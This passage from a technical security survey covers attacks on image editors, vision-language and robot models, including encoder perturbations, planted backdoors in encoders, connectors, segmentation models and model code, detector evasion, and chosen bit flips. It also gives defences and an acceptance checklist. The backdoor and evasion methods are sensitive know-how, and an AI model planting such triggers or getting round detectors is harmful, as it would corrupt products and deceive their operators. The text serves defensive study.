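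Yang and colleagues also followed a pixel attack through the denoiser of a model with no encoder. The disturbance was small in the first half of the network, peaked partway through the second half and shrank before the output. They suspect it shrank because shortcut connections carry less disturbed features from early layers to late ones. So even a large change inside a denoiser block may not reach the final image.

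The second and third rows of the table still conflict, even though both attacks alter pixels and aim at the encoder's output. Xue and colleagues used 100 search steps, whereas Zhang and colleagues used 15. Xue and colleagues also pulled the encoding towards a chosen pattern instead of only pushing it away from the original. The strength of the edit probably matters as well, because a stronger edit adds more noise to the latent, and heavy noise makes an encoder attack look weak. In *VOID*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate that at 70 per cent of the full noise schedule, a change in the latent shrinks to about a fifth of its size. Zhang and colleagues tested at a strength of 0.7, whereas the examples that Xue and colleagues show are at 0.2 and 0.3.

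The failed latent attacks are also only limited evidence that the denoiser is robust. Their budget was ten times the pixel budget, which was large enough to include roughly the same latents that the pixel attacks had produced, and those latents did spoil the edits. Harmful latents of about that size therefore exist, but a search guided by the denoiser's error didn't find them. The safest reading is that the denoiser is hard to fool with this kind of search but doesn't repair a latent that the encoder got wrong.

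Another way to check the diagnosis is to repair the suspected component. If the damage disappears after the encoder and decoder are retrained, it probably came through the encoder. *CAT* (2025) attributes the effect of protective perturbations to distorted latents, and retrains both components on protected images to undo the distortion. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) reports that adversarial fine-tuning of the encoder and decoder makes them much more robust to such attacks.

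An assessor can avoid most of this confusion by running each loss twice, once changing the pixels and once changing the latent, and by scoring the finished edit at several strengths. Recording how far the latent moves in every run, including those aimed at the denoiser, also helps.

### Emptying the encoder's output

If the encoder is the weak component, an attacker may not need the rest of the generator. Stable Diffusion's encoder is a variational autoencoder, which outputs a mean *μ* and a standard deviation *σ* for each number in the latent. The latent is a random draw, *z = μ + σn*, where *n* is standard Gaussian noise. Such encoders sometimes undergo posterior collapse during training, where they output nearly the same distribution for every picture and the latent stops carrying information about the picture.

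Guo, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *A Grey-box Attack against Latent Diffusion Model-based Image Editing by Posterior Collapse*, cause this failure on purpose in a trained encoder. They search for the perturbation that brings the encoder's distribution closest to a Gaussian with mean zero and variance *v*, by minimising

$$L = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \left( \frac{\sigma_i^2+\mu_i^2}{v} - 1 + \ln\frac{v}{\sigma_i^2} \right)$$

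When *v* is 1, a latent number with a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.01 adds about 3.8 to the loss. If the perturbation moves the mean to 0.1 and the variance to 0.9, the number adds less than 0.01 and carries almost no information about the picture. A smaller *v* penalises the mean more heavily and makes the collapsed latent less noisy.

The attack targets only the encoder, which holds just 3.39 per cent of the generator's parameters. When Guo and colleagues edited the altered pictures with an empty prompt, the results lost the structure of the originals. The attack also has a good chance of transferring between Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.0, because 2.0's autoencoder is essentially a fine-tuned copy of 1.5's.

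### VOID and the imitator who retrains everything

VOID, a method by Qiu and colleagues, keeps the mean unchanged and makes the spread as large as possible. With a mean of 1 and a spread of 0.01, every draw lands close to 1. With a spread of 5, about a third of the draws fall below −4 or above 6, and the denoiser receives mostly noise.

They chose the spread because it is more sensitive. On average across five encoders, the spread could change 6.5 times as much as the picture, and the mean only 0.8 times as much. Xue and colleagues instead found tenfold growth, possibly because they measured something different. Stable Diffusion 1.5 compresses 786,432 pixel values into 16,384 latent numbers, or one for every 48. If the factor refers to the total size of the change (the square root of the sum of squares), the 0.67 for this encoder's mean still allows each latent number to change by up to 0.67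 × √48, or about 4.6, times as much as each pixel value.

VOID also has a loss on the denoiser, which weakens the signal that steers the edit towards the prompt, and a mask that keeps the perturbation in the more textured half of the picture. At 8/255, it produced an average FID of 365 across five datasets and six methods of imitation, while the best of 24 earlier protections reached 113 and random noise reached 14. The encoder loss alone, without the mask, scored 366. Adding the denoiser loss lowered this to 350. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, which the search hadn't used, it raised the score from 366 to 385. So the encoder loss accounts for essentially all the damage on the original model, and the denoiser loss helps mainly with transfer to other models.

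Qiu and colleagues then tested an imitator who retrains the whole pipeline, fine-tuning the autoencoder and denoiser together until editing a protected picture with its own caption gives back the same picture. In a stronger version, the imitator also trains the encoder's distribution to be closer to a standard Gaussian, to undo the inflated spread.

| Model retrained | FID after retraining | With the extra correction |
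|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 247 | 219 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 199 | 176 |

Without retraining, simple edits of the same dataset scored about 300 on both models, so retraining seems to have undone much of the protection. But the pictures were still badly blurred, and retraining took about two hours and 79 gigabytes of memory on one data-centre graphics card.

The extra correction may have been the wrong one. A standard Gaussian has a spread of 1, but encoders of this type usually give clean pictures a far smaller spread, so the retrained encoder could still be adding a lot of noise. A better-informed imitator would train towards the spread of clean pictures. Ignoring the spread and using the mean as the latent would be simpler still, because it takes no training. An owner should try this before relying on VOID, since VOID's main loss acts only on the spread.

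### Does the finding hold for transformer-based editors?

Newer editors such as FLUX.1 Kontext, FLUX.2 and FIBO Edit replace the convolutional denoiser with a transformer, but they still encode the owner's picture first. The transformer processes that picture's tokens alongside those of the prompt and the new picture, and attention carries information between the three groups.

Attacks on the older design don't carry over reliably. In *DeContext as Defense*, Shen, Cui and Yang (2025) tried to increase FLUX.1 Kontext's training error, but this caused only mild blur and changes in lighting. Cutting the attention from the new picture to the original did separate the two, so they built a perturbation that reduces this attention.

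*Copying As Defense* (Abdel Magid, Chun and colleagues, 2026) does the reverse, making the new picture's tokens put almost all their attention weight on the original. Each token's weights add up to one, so this leaves little for the prompt, and the model copies the original instead of editing it. The paper compares both methods with an encoder-only attack that pulls the encoding towards that of a plain grey image. The table gives the share of edits that succeeded at a budget of 12/255, as judged by a vision-language model.

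| Editor and pictures | No protection | Encoder only | Less attention to the original | More attention to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Kontext, portraits | 82.0% | 78.0% | 21.0% | 16.0% |
| FLUX.1 Kontext, full body | 81.6% | 81.8% | 24.9% | 5.1% |
| FIBO Edit, portraits | 80.0% | 82.3% | 59.7% | 18.3% |
| FIBO Edit, full body | 81.8% | 81.3% | 66.4% | 56.4% |

The encoder attack had almost no effect. Attention losses with opposite aims can both work, seemingly in part because they act on different layers. When Abdel Magid and colleagues reduced attention in the early layers that their own method uses, 80.7 per cent of the full-body edits on FLUX.1 Kontext still succeeded. Shen and colleagues' method acts on later layers.

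Encoder attacks do work on FLUX.2, however. *VETO* (Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them on 300 edits, of which 78.7 per cent succeeded without protection. The grey-image attack cut this to 10.0 per cent at 16/255, and an attack that pushes the encoding away from the original cut it to 10.7 per cent at 8/255. The paper's own method, which spreads attention across the whole picture, cut it to 2.7 per cent at only 4/255, with less visible distortion. On FIBO Edit, the grey-image attack cut the success rate only from 57.0 to 33.3 per cent, even at 32/255.

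The two sets of FIBO results are compatible, since the encoder attack may need a larger budget on that model. The FLUX results probably differ because FLUX.1 Kontext and FLUX.2 are different models, so an assessor can't assume that if one version's encoder is weak, the next version's will be too.

VOID perturbations computed on Stable Diffusion 1.5 had some effect on both generations of FLUX. Qiu and colleagues report an FID of 105 on FLUX.1 Kontext and 87 on FLUX.2 Klein, a smaller relative of FLUX.2, compared with 8 and 11 for random noise. The edits had strong colour shifts and distorted content but didn't dissolve into noise as they did on Stable Diffusion. The difference between the encoders may be enough to explain this. It might also be because some set-ups for these editors, such as that of Abdel Magid and colleagues, already use the mean as the latent.

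The attention attacks also alter pixels, which pass through the encoder, so none of this shows that the transformer itself is weak. Grebe and colleagues come closest to separating the routes an attack can take. During their search, the encoded picture enters the transformer twice, once as the original and once, with noise added, in place of the unfinished new picture. On FLUX.2, 3.3 per cent of edits succeeded when the search followed the gradient only through the noisy copy, compared with 22.0 per cent when it followed the gradient only through the original. On FIBO Edit, the route made no difference. The missing experiment would use the same attention loss but add the change after the encoder, as Xue and colleagues did on the older design.

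## Checking components obtained from others for hidden triggers

The tests described so far are for unintended weaknesses. A backdoor is a weakness that someone deliberately plants in a component before delivery, by training it on altered examples or editing it directly. Anyone who knows the trigger can then activate the backdoor by adding the trigger to an input, without computing a gradient or having any access to the finished product.

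A backdoored component can pass ordinary tests because its maker designs it to pass them. Suppose *e* is the clean encoder, *e′* the backdoored one and *x ⊕ Δ* a picture with the trigger added. The attacker wants

$$e'(x) \approx e(x) \quad\text{and}\quad e'(x \oplus \Delta) \approx e(x_{target})$$

Standard benchmarks are unlikely to reveal a hidden trigger, because the first condition keeps scores steady and the benchmarks rarely contain the trigger. Robustness tests don't help much either. A search for harmful perturbations also succeeds on clean encoders, so finding one is not evidence of tampering.

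### A backdoor in the vision encoder

In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, Liu and Zhang (2025) built encoders with hidden triggers using a method called BadVision. The attacker has a public encoder and 5,000 ordinary photographs, but knows nothing about the products that will use the encoder. The trigger is a single faint pattern that works on any picture and changes each pixel value by at most 8/255 of the full range.

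The method first computes the pattern on the clean encoder so that it brings the encodings of many pictures close to that of a target picture. It then retrains the encoder to close the remaining gap, which requires smaller changes to the weights than starting from an arbitrary trigger. With LLaVA-1.5's original encoder, a universal perturbation of the same size as the pattern made the model describe the target in 10 to 53 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset, whereas with the backdoored encoder the rate was 100 per cent on all five datasets. On EVA, the encoder in MiniGPT-4, the rate rose from at most 3 per cent to at least 98 per cent.

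On clean pictures, LLaVA's scores on eight benchmarks fell by an average of only 1.4 points. On pictures with the trigger, the average relative drop was 77.6 per cent. The backdoor also worked every time in the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA without further training, as expected, since the two models share an encoder.

A tester could easily miss a drop of 1.4 points, but comparing the encoder's outputs with the original's reveals more. For the same clean picture, the cosine similarity between the original and backdoored encoders' outputs averaged about 0.95 for CLIP and 0.85 to 0.88 for EVA. An exact copy would score 1, apart from rounding. If the provider describes the file as an unmodified copy, anyone with the original can disprove that claim in minutes. If the provider says they fine-tuned the encoder, some difference is normal, so a score of 0.95 doesn't show whether it has a backdoor.

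DECREE, an existing detector, doesn't need the original encoder. It searches for the smallest pattern that makes the encodings of different pictures cluster together, and flags the encoder if the ratio of the pattern's size to the maximum possible size is below 0.1. It caught an older attack, BadEncoder, in both encoders but missed BadVision, whose ratios of 0.220 and 0.498 were close to those of clean encoders. To evade such detection, Liu and Zhang repeatedly searched for clustering patterns during training and taught the encoder to respond to them as the clean encoder would.

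### A backdoor in the connector alone

*ProjLens* (2026) shows that an attacker doesn't need to modify the encoder. In its threat model, a developer fine-tunes LLaVA-1.5-7B's connector on outside data with one poisoned example for every ten clean ones, while the encoder and language backbone stay frozen. The last column gives the score on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in the picture. The original model scored 80.2.

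| Trigger in the picture | Planted behaviour | Success | POPE score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise over the whole picture | refuses to answer | 91.8% | 80.9 |
| Coloured patch in a fixed place | adds a set phrase to the caption | 98.3% | 79.2 |
| Icon in a random place | describes a different picture | 97.0% | 82.2 |
| Oil-painting style | gives harmful answers | 82.0% | 62.5 |

An ordinary test would probably catch the last backdoor, because it lowered the POPE score by 17.7 points. The others left the score almost unchanged. Clean scores rose on the tasks used for fine-tuning, for example from 57.9 to 66.7 per cent on VQAv2. But those gains are relative to the connector before fine-tuning, and a connector fine-tuned on the clean examples alone would be a fairer baseline.

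Some triggers rarely worked. The refusal backdoor succeeded only 1.5 per cent of the time with a small patch and 7.7 per cent with noise in one small area.

The connector is tiny compared with the backbone, but all the visual information reaches the backbone through it. The backbone can already write refusals, so the connector only has to steer it toward one. *ProjLens* found that fine-tuning on poisoned data shifts all the converted tokens in nearly the same direction. For the refusal backdoor, translating this direction into words gives fragments such as "I" and "m", which could begin "I'm sorry".

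The shift is larger for longer encoder tokens, with a correlation above 0.95 between shift size and token length. Suppose each token shifts by a tenth of its length, and the backbone refuses when the typical shift exceeds 2. Tokens of length 15 from a clean picture shift by 1.5, so the backbone answers normally. If the trigger stretches the tokens to length 25, they shift by 2.5 and the backbone refuses.

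This account rests largely on correlation, but it fits the finding that clean pictures also shift part of the way. For these pictures, the measured probability of a refusal rose from 13.3 to 50.9 per cent, although the model still answered normally. Testers would miss this if they read only the answers. To find it in the probabilities, they would have to guess which phrase to look for.

The same work looked for neurons in the connector that respond only to the trigger and found none, so a tester can't remove the backdoor by deleting a few suspicious neurons. It also found that a small part of the change that poisoning made to the weights accounts for much of the backdoor. Subtracting the strongest single pattern of change from the connector's second layer raised the accuracy of the refusing model from 6.0 to 65.6 per cent. The same kind of repair did little against the planted phrase, raising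 the caption score from 0.37 to at most 0.42, compared with 0.92 on clean pictures. The repair also requires a copy of the connector from before the poisoning.

### Backdoors in segmentation models

The attacker in *Poisoning the Pixels* can alter a small share of the training images and their labels but has no access to the model. The attack, BadSeg, uses a semi-transparent circle or triangle as the trigger, which an attacker could also print as a sticker. A substitute model helps the attacker choose the trigger's shape, size and position, and find pairs of classes that are easy to confuse, such as cars and road.

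On street scenes, the attack succeeded on 91 to 98 per cent of its targets across three models. It could make the models label cars as road, road as cars, cars as people or pavement as road. Another version works only on red cars that carry the trigger, with success rates of 90 to 99 per cent, so a tester who put the right sticker on a blue car would see nothing wrong.

The effect on clean pictures is small for only some of the models, although the paper describes it as small. ConvNeXt-T's mean overlap fell from 63.2 per cent to 62.6 at worst. PSPNet's fell from 58.9 per cent to between 49.1 and 50.5 under three of the four attacks, a drop that a buyer who knew the model's published score should notice.

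For SAM, attack success rates were 91.3 per cent for distorting a mask, 90.8 per cent for erasing one and 91.7 per cent for creating a false one. These figures are for the whole model, so an assessor can't use them to decide which component to replace.

The researchers also tried six defences that the attack was not designed to evade. Fine-tuning on clean data amounting to 10 per cent of the set helped most, but 49 to 58 per cent of the attacks still worked. Removing the least active channels had almost no effect. A method meant to filter out poisoned examples during training left at least 77 per cent of the attacks working. Three detectors of triggered pictures mostly did little better than guessing. They are built to detect something unusual about the picture as a whole, whereas a segmentation backdoor may change only the labels of one car in a street scene.

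### A backdoor in the code

A downloaded model often includes code that defines how its layers fit together. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, hid the backdoor there. Their attacker is a malicious provider, or someone who has broken into a provider's account, and doesn't need to train anything or poison any data. The added code changes the model's internal state *φ* at one layer:

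$$\tilde{\phi}(x) = \phi(x) + s\,T(x)$$

*T(x)* is 1 if the text contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't, and *s* is a fixed list of numbers that pushes the model towards a chosen behaviour. Without the trigger, the added term is practically zero, so clean accuracy stays the same. The trigger check has no trainable weights, so later fine-tuning doesn't disable it.

With the trigger, Qwen3-VL refused every question, and LLaVA-1.5 refused 98.7 per cent on one dataset and 99.8 per cent on another. A second version made both models name BMW as the maker of almost any car. In image generators, the researchers changed only the text encoders and used a Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin "o" as the trigger. FLUX.1 then put violent content into 91.4 per cent of pictures made from harmless captions, and Stable Diffusion 2.1 into 27.0 per cent.

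The word "image" triggered the refusals. It would be a poor choice for a real attacker because many ordinary questions contain it, so routine testing would soon expose the backdoor. The Cyrillic letter is a more realistic trigger.

Briglia and colleagues tested whether people could spot the added code by giving 14 machine learning practitioners a clean and a backdoored file for each of two models, Qwen3-VL and BLIP. The added code made up about 1 to 1.5 per cent of a backdoored file. Nobody raised a security concern in the first 15 minutes, before any warning was given. When asked which version they preferred, 8 chose the backdoored file for Qwen3-VL and 10 chose it for BLIP. Participants were then warned and given five more minutes. One person found the backdoor in Qwen3-VL, nobody found the one in BLIP, and several people marked harmless code as suspicious.

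Fourteen people are too few to estimate a detection rate reliably, and 20 minutes is short for a security review. The reviewers had both versions of each file but didn't know which was the original, whereas an assessor with a trusted copy does. The assessor can then use a program to list every changed line, and can reject any change that the provider can't explain, even without working out what it does.

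Checking only the learned weights isn't enough, because in the implementation that Briglia and colleagues describe, *s* is stored with the weights but not listed as trainable. Comparing everything in the file would show an extra entry, unless the attacker moved *s* into the code.

### Watching the model's internal states

The same researchers built a detector that runs alongside the model. It measures the cosine similarity between each layer's internal states and the next layer's, then compares the resulting profile with profiles from clean inputs. A sudden shift in the internal states at one layer makes the profile unusual. For Qwen3-VL, the detector flagged all 500 triggered prompts, with false alarms on 2.6 per cent of clean ones. For BLIP, it flagged 92.4 per cent of triggered prompts, with false alarms on 9.9 per cent of clean ones.

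Even a false-alarm rate of 2.6 per cent is high if attacks are rare. If one query in 10,000 contains the trigger, the operator gets about 260 false alarms for each real one. It helps to remove the most influential word from a flagged query and run the detector again. For Qwen3-VL, this cleared the alarm in 98.2 per cent of triggered cases, indicating that the removed word was the trigger.

The clean prompts in this test didn't contain the trigger word, so the detector may be responding partly to the word itself and not only to the push. Running the triggered prompts through the unmodified model would show whether it is. The detector can't find a backdoor until someone uses the trigger, so it is of limited use for checking a component on delivery. Briglia and colleagues point out that an informed attacker could spread the push over several layers, but they didn't test this.

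### Repairing a connector

*Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; not the group that made BadVision) reports a difference between clean and poisoned connectors that shows up without the trigger. The researchers let each weight in LLaVA-1.5's connector change by up to a fixed percentage and searched for the changes that most increased the model's error on clean pictures. At a limit of 10 per cent, for example, a weight of 2.0 could move to anything between 1.8 and 2.2. As the limit grew, the error rose more in connectors with any of three backdoors than in a clean one.

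The results of *ProjLens* suggest a possible reason. If a poisoned connector already pushes clean pictures part of the way towards the planted answer, a small further change could do more harm. Nobody seems to have tested this. Assessors can't yet use the difference to detect poisoned connectors, because the comparison involved only one model and they would need to know how much the error rises in a normal connector.

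Liu and colleagues use it to decide what to repair. Each output channel of a connector layer corresponds to one row of its weight matrix. The method temporarily replaces the channel's output *u* with

$$\tilde{u}_i = \theta_i\,(1+\delta_i)\,u_i, \qquad |\delta_i| \le 0.016$$

The method searches for disturbances *δ* that increase the error on clean examples, then adjusts each channel's score *θ*, between 0 and 1, to reduce that error. A small penalty pushes every score down. The channels most sensitive to disturbance tend to end up with the lowest scores. The method then restores the lowest-scoring 30 per cent of channels in each layer to their values in the original connector. This requires 256 clean examples and a trusted copy of the original connector.

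The experiments covered six backdoors, two models and two tasks. In every case, at least 90 per cent of attacks worked before the repair and at most 1.7 per cent worked afterwards. Caption scores on clean pictures fell by less than 5 points, and some rose. Clean performance dropped substantially in only one case, LLaVA's question answering with a backdoor called VLOOD, where accuracy fell from 41.6 to 26.6 per cent. That model was already damaged before the repair, since the other backdoored versions scored about 74 per cent, and an ordinary test would have rejected it.

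Part of the benefit comes from restoring channels, whichever ones are chosen. For LLaVA captions, restoring a random 30 per cent of channels cut one backdoor's success rate from 99.4 to 0.7 per cent, but left another's at 34.1 per cent. On Qwen3-VL, random choice left success rates of up to 67.8 per cent, so choosing channels by their scores matters much more there. Fine-tuning the connector on clean data was unreliable, removing some backdoors completely but leaving others with success rates above 99 per cent. Restoring all the channels removed the four backdoors tested this way, but cut the caption score to 68.8 because it also undid the useful fine-tuning.

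Unlike most of the checks here, this repair has been tested against attackers who knew about it. The strongest attacker simulated the whole repair while training the backdoor. Across four backdoors in Qwen3-VL's captioning, no informed attacker had a success rate above 2.9 per cent after the repair. This is encouraging, but the informed attacks may not have been trained very effectively, because most did worse than the standard attacks, which an informed attacker could also use. The tests also covered only backdoors in the connector, and the method can't remove backdoors from the encoder, the backbone or the code.

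| Check or repair | What it needs | What it misses | Tested against an informed attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean benchmark scores | Test data and a trusted version's scores | Backdoors that preserve clean behaviour | Attackers aim to pass it and often do |
| Comparison with a trusted copy | The original files, from an independent source | Tampering in the original, or hidden in a declared change | No |
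| DECREE | The encoder's weights and some pictures | BadVision | Yes, and it failed |
| Code review by people | The source code and time | Added code that resembles the rest | In effect, since the attackers wrote the code to blend in |
| Hidden-state detector | Internal states during use, and clean data | Triggers that nobody has used yet | No |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | Clean training data | About half of BadSeg's attacks and some connector backdoors | No |
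| Channel restoration | The original connector and 256 clean examples | Backdoors outside the connector | Yes, and it held on one model and task |

### Accepting a downloaded component

1. Ask the provider which public release the component comes from and what they changed. If they say it is unmodified, get the original publisher's hash through a separate channel and compare it with the file's. A hash from the same page as the file is weak evidence, because whoever replaced the file could have replaced the hash too. If the provider has quantized the weights, do the same conversion on the original and compare the results.
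2. Load the weights into a model definition from a trusted source, with the provider's own code switched off. This isn't always possible. Phi-3.5-Vision, for example, requires permission to run code from its repository. In that case, run the code on an isolated machine and list every difference from the nearest trusted version, including stored numbers that have no counterpart there.
3. Run the component and the original on the same clean inputs. Compare their outputs as well as their scores, and include tasks that the provider didn't train for. Ask about any drop that the declared changes don't explain.
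4. Try a range of possible triggers: patches, noise, changes of style, common words and look-alike letters. Look for unrelated inputs that produce the same answer. For an encoder, run DECREE too. A positive result is a good reason to reject the component, but a negative one is only weak evidence that it is clean.
5. If a trusted original exists and the product doesn't need the provider's changes, use the original. If it needs them, fine-tune the original on data from a known source. Channel restoration is an option for a connector when neither is practical, and the assessor should then repeat steps 3 and 4 on the repaired version.
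6. Where the product gives access to internal states, run a detector during use and keep the flagged inputs for inspection.
7. Record the hashes of the accepted weights and code, and check them each time the system loads. Repeat the procedure after every update. A hash of the stored file can't show a change in the running copy, and bit flips in memory can install a backdoor after the file has passed every check.

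## Testing what happens when stored weights are corrupted

A running model's weights sit in memory as binary digits, and a hardware fault can flip any of these digits. Many operators store each weight as a whole number from −128 to 127, along with a scale that converts it back to a fraction. If the number is 5 and the scale is 0.01, the weight is 0.05. In binary, 5 is 00000101, where the leftmost digit, the sign bit, counts for −128. If that digit flips, the number becomes −128 + 5 = −123, and the weight moves from 0.05 to −1.23. If the rightmost digit flips instead, 5 becomes 4 and the weight moves only to 0.04.

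A flip can do much more in bfloat16, a 16-bit floating-point format commonly used for large models. Eight of its bits hold an exponent, and flipping the highest of these multiplies a small weight by 2¹²⁸, which turns 0.05 into about 1.7 × 10³⁷. Coalson, Aahad and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on three video generators in *On the Resilience of Text-to-Video Diffusion Models to Hardware Faults*. For each video, they flipped two random bits in one random weight of the denoiser, because two flips are the fewest that standard error-correcting memory can't repair. For Latte, one of the three generators, scores fell by an average of 46.3 per cent when the top exponent bit was the higher of the two flipped bits, and by at most 3.4 per cent when the higher bit was in any other position.

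Averaged over all the faults, total scores fell by less than 4 per cent, but 28 per cent of the 150 videos that the researchers inspected after such faults had visible changes, such as an added tree or a screen full of static. The drop in score also depended on the number format. CogVideoX, another of the models, lost 3.1 per cent of its score in bfloat16 but only 1.2 per cent in float16, which has fewer exponent bits.

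### Why chosen flips do more harm than random ones

For small changes to the weights, the change in a model's error is roughly

$$\Delta L \approx \sum_i g_i\,\Delta w_i$$

where Δ*wᵢ* is the change in weight *i* and *gᵢ* is the gradient, which measures how strongly the error responds to that weight. Most gradients are tiny. Random flips also push the error up in some places and down in others, so their effects partly cancel. An attacker who has the weights can compute the gradients and pick flips that have large effects in the same direction. A model with 7 billion 8-bit weights has 56 billion bits, so a random flip is very unlikely to hit one of the few that matter most. The formula ignores interactions between flips, so a tester still has to apply them and measure the result.

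*Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared random and chosen bit flips on OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs movements directly as numbers. With 8-bit weights, 300 random flips changed the movement by about 0.004, while three chosen flips changed it by 0.83, slightly more than the typical size of the model's movements (0.80).

However, random flips can be harmful in some formats. In *FlipVLA*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) flipped 68 random bits in OpenVLA-OFT with 16-bit weights, and the robot failed every task. About four of those flips would have hit the top exponent bit, which probably explains the failure. Gao and colleagues likewise found that ten or more random flips produced invalid numbers in bfloat16. This is another reason to test the model in its deployed format.

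### Three flips in a robot model

Gao and colleagues also attacked the original OpenVLA, which outputs movements as tokens, on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks. The table's last column gives the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate after the attack, because zero successes in 30 or 50 trials doesn't prove that the true rate is zero.

| Task set | Clean success | Chosen flips that brought success to 0% | Trials | True rate could be as high as |
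|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 88.0% | 3 | 50 | 7.1% |
| Object | 80.0% | 5 | 30 | 11.6% |
| Goal | 83.3% | 2 | 30 | 11.6% |
| Long | 50.0% | 1 | 30 | 11.6% |

On the Spatial tasks, success fell from 88 to 80 per cent after 300 random flips. The fall was probably chance, because the average over five random draws was 90 per cent.

Gao and colleagues attribute the collapse to errors that build up over about 200 steps, as each wrong movement changes the next camera image. They call the deviation at each step modest, but it averaged 0.105, or 62 per cent of this model's typical movement (0.169), so the robot might have failed even without much build-up.

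Two other robot models, π0 and π0.5, needed far more flips to fail. Success on the Spatial tasks reached zero at about 100 flips for π0 and 300 for π0.5. Both models use flow matching, which starts from random numbers and refines them into a movement over several steps. This refinement may dampen the errors, but the experiments didn't establish this.

These numbers depend on how well the attacker searches, so they are not safety margins. An earlier version of the search needed about 1,000 flips to stop π0. With another version, π0 still succeeded 76.7 per cent of the time after 1,000 flips, because the gradient of the search's loss was zero at the unaltered weights, as it is for an encoder attack without a random start.

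The researchers also ran π0.5 on a real arm that had to place a block in a bowl. The model succeeded in 14 of 20 trials with intact weights, none of 20 after 100 chosen bit flips, and 16 of 20 after 100 random ones. Of the 100 chosen weights, 99 were in the layer that outputs the movement, and 96 of the flips hit sign bits, whereas the random flips were spread across the whole model and all eight bit positions. A closer control would flip random sign bits in the output layer, which would show whether an attacker has to choose the weights carefully or only has to hit that layer.

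### Can an attacker hit the right bits?

Gao and colleagues emulated every fault in software, including those on the real arm, by writing the changed values into the model. Their results show what would happen if those bits flipped, but not whether anyone could flip them in a running machine.

Real faults in graphics memory are possible. *GPUHammer* (2025) describes a Rowhammer attack that caused up to eight bit flips on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation graphics card. The attack's developers, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), showed that a single real flip could cut a model's accuracy from 80 to 0.1 per cent. Eight flips are more than the one to five that stopped OpenVLA, but they would have to land on the right bits, and an attacker can't freely choose which memory cells are weak. Nobody seems to have produced close to 100 chosen flips in a robot model's memory.

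A dishonest provider could make the location problem easier by moving the sensitive weights. *RegionAlign* (Wang, Larson and colleagues, 2026) relies on the fact that a network's internal channels can be reordered without changing its output. For example, if one layer computes two intermediate numbers and the next layer combines them, swapping the two rows of weights in the first layer and the matching columns in the second gives the same result. The provider uses such swaps to gather weights that are dangerous to flip into one small region of storage, where someone with physical access to the machine would later aim a fault.

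Most of the damaging flips hit the highest bit of a weight near zero, as in the example of 5 and −123. Each row of weights has its own scale, so the same flip causes a larger change in a row with a larger scale. In one layer of StableLM2-1.6B, a small language model, reordering replaced a row whose largest weight was 0.11 with one whose largest was 1.10. One chosen flip then raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 11.5 to 68.3. With the original order or a random one, perplexity stayed near 11.5. In the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-3B, one flip in a reordered region lowered the scores on two sets of questions about pictures from 60 and 88 to below 1.

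Those results come from the regions that most favoured the attack. The team tested 12 regions for each of 18 combinations of model and task. The reordered model failed by the team's criterion, while both other versions held up, in only 15 of these 216 tests. But a buyer who checks only the model's answers, or the overall distribution of its weights, would not notice the reordering. Comparing the file's hash with the original's would reveal it, and loading a trusted original would avoid it.

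The team also aimed electromagnetic pulses at the memory of an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Thor, a computer for robots, while it held a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. Of 2,500 attempts, 12 changed stored weights and none hit the target region. Each successful attempt changed between 8 and 112 weights, with flips in both directions. The target was less than 1/300,000 of the model, so 12 unguided hits would almost certainly miss it. The trial confirms that such faults occur, but it didn't measure how often an attacker with better timing would succeed.

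### Bits chosen on a public language model

An attacker may be able to choose which bits to flip without the deployed product's weights. In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) chose bits in three public language models, then flipped the bits at the same positions in vision-language models built on them. Further training may have changed the values of those weights, but their positions in the network were the same. They flipped one bit in one 8-bit weight at a time, again in software, and did not change the vision encoder or connector.

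They took 64 bits from each of five published search methods. For two of the methods, the table shows how many of the 64 bits cut accuracy on questions about pictures by at least half when flipped. A range means the count differed among the three vision-language models with the same backbone.

| Public language model | AttentionBreaker | Progressive Bit Search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 64 | 2 |
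| Mistral-7B | 62–63 | 33–46 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0 | 5–6 |

The choice of method can change which models seem more robust. Models built on Llama-2 look extremely fragile and those built on Gemma-2 look safe under the first method, but Gemma-2 looks slightly worse than Llama-2 under the second. Across all five methods, the Gemma-2 models were the hardest to damage, but corrupting one bit could still do it.

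The text-only Gemma-2 was also hard to damage, so the training that turned it into a vision-language model is unlikely to be the reason. Wang and colleagues suspect that Gemma-2 has fewer extreme internal values, but they didn't test this. It is also a smaller model than the other two. (The paper's text lists first-generation PaliGemma models for the Gemma-2 comparison, while its results table lists PaliGemma 2, so anyone repeating the test should check which versions they used.)

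Flipping any one of the 64 bits from AttentionBreaker halved accuracy in the vision-language models, but only one of the flips did so in Llama-2 itself. The difference probably comes from the scoring, not from vision making Llama-2 more fragile. Llama-2 answered four-way multiple-choice questions and got 47.1 per cent right when intact, so even a fall to pure guessing would be a relative drop of only 47 per cent, too small to count as halving. Perplexity is a clearer measure, and 61 of the 64 flips raised it above 1,000 in the text-only model.

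Many of the damaged models gave the same output, such as a blank line, to more than half of the questions. An operator can watch for this with little overhead, but this check won't catch every fault. In Mistral-7B, at least 31 of the 64 bits from Progressive Bit Search halved accuracy without making any single answer dominant.

### Flips that cause harm only on cue

Corrupted weights are harder to notice when they make a model fail only occasionally. In FlipVLA, Zhao and colleagues chose 68 bit flips in the connector of OpenVLA-OFT that make the robot fail only when a red mug, the trigger, is in view. Some of the flips make one internal channel respond to the mug, and the rest strengthen that channel's effect on the robot's movements. This backdoor requires no training, unlike those already built into a component when it is supplied.

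| Scene | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| No added object | 97.6% | 98.0% |
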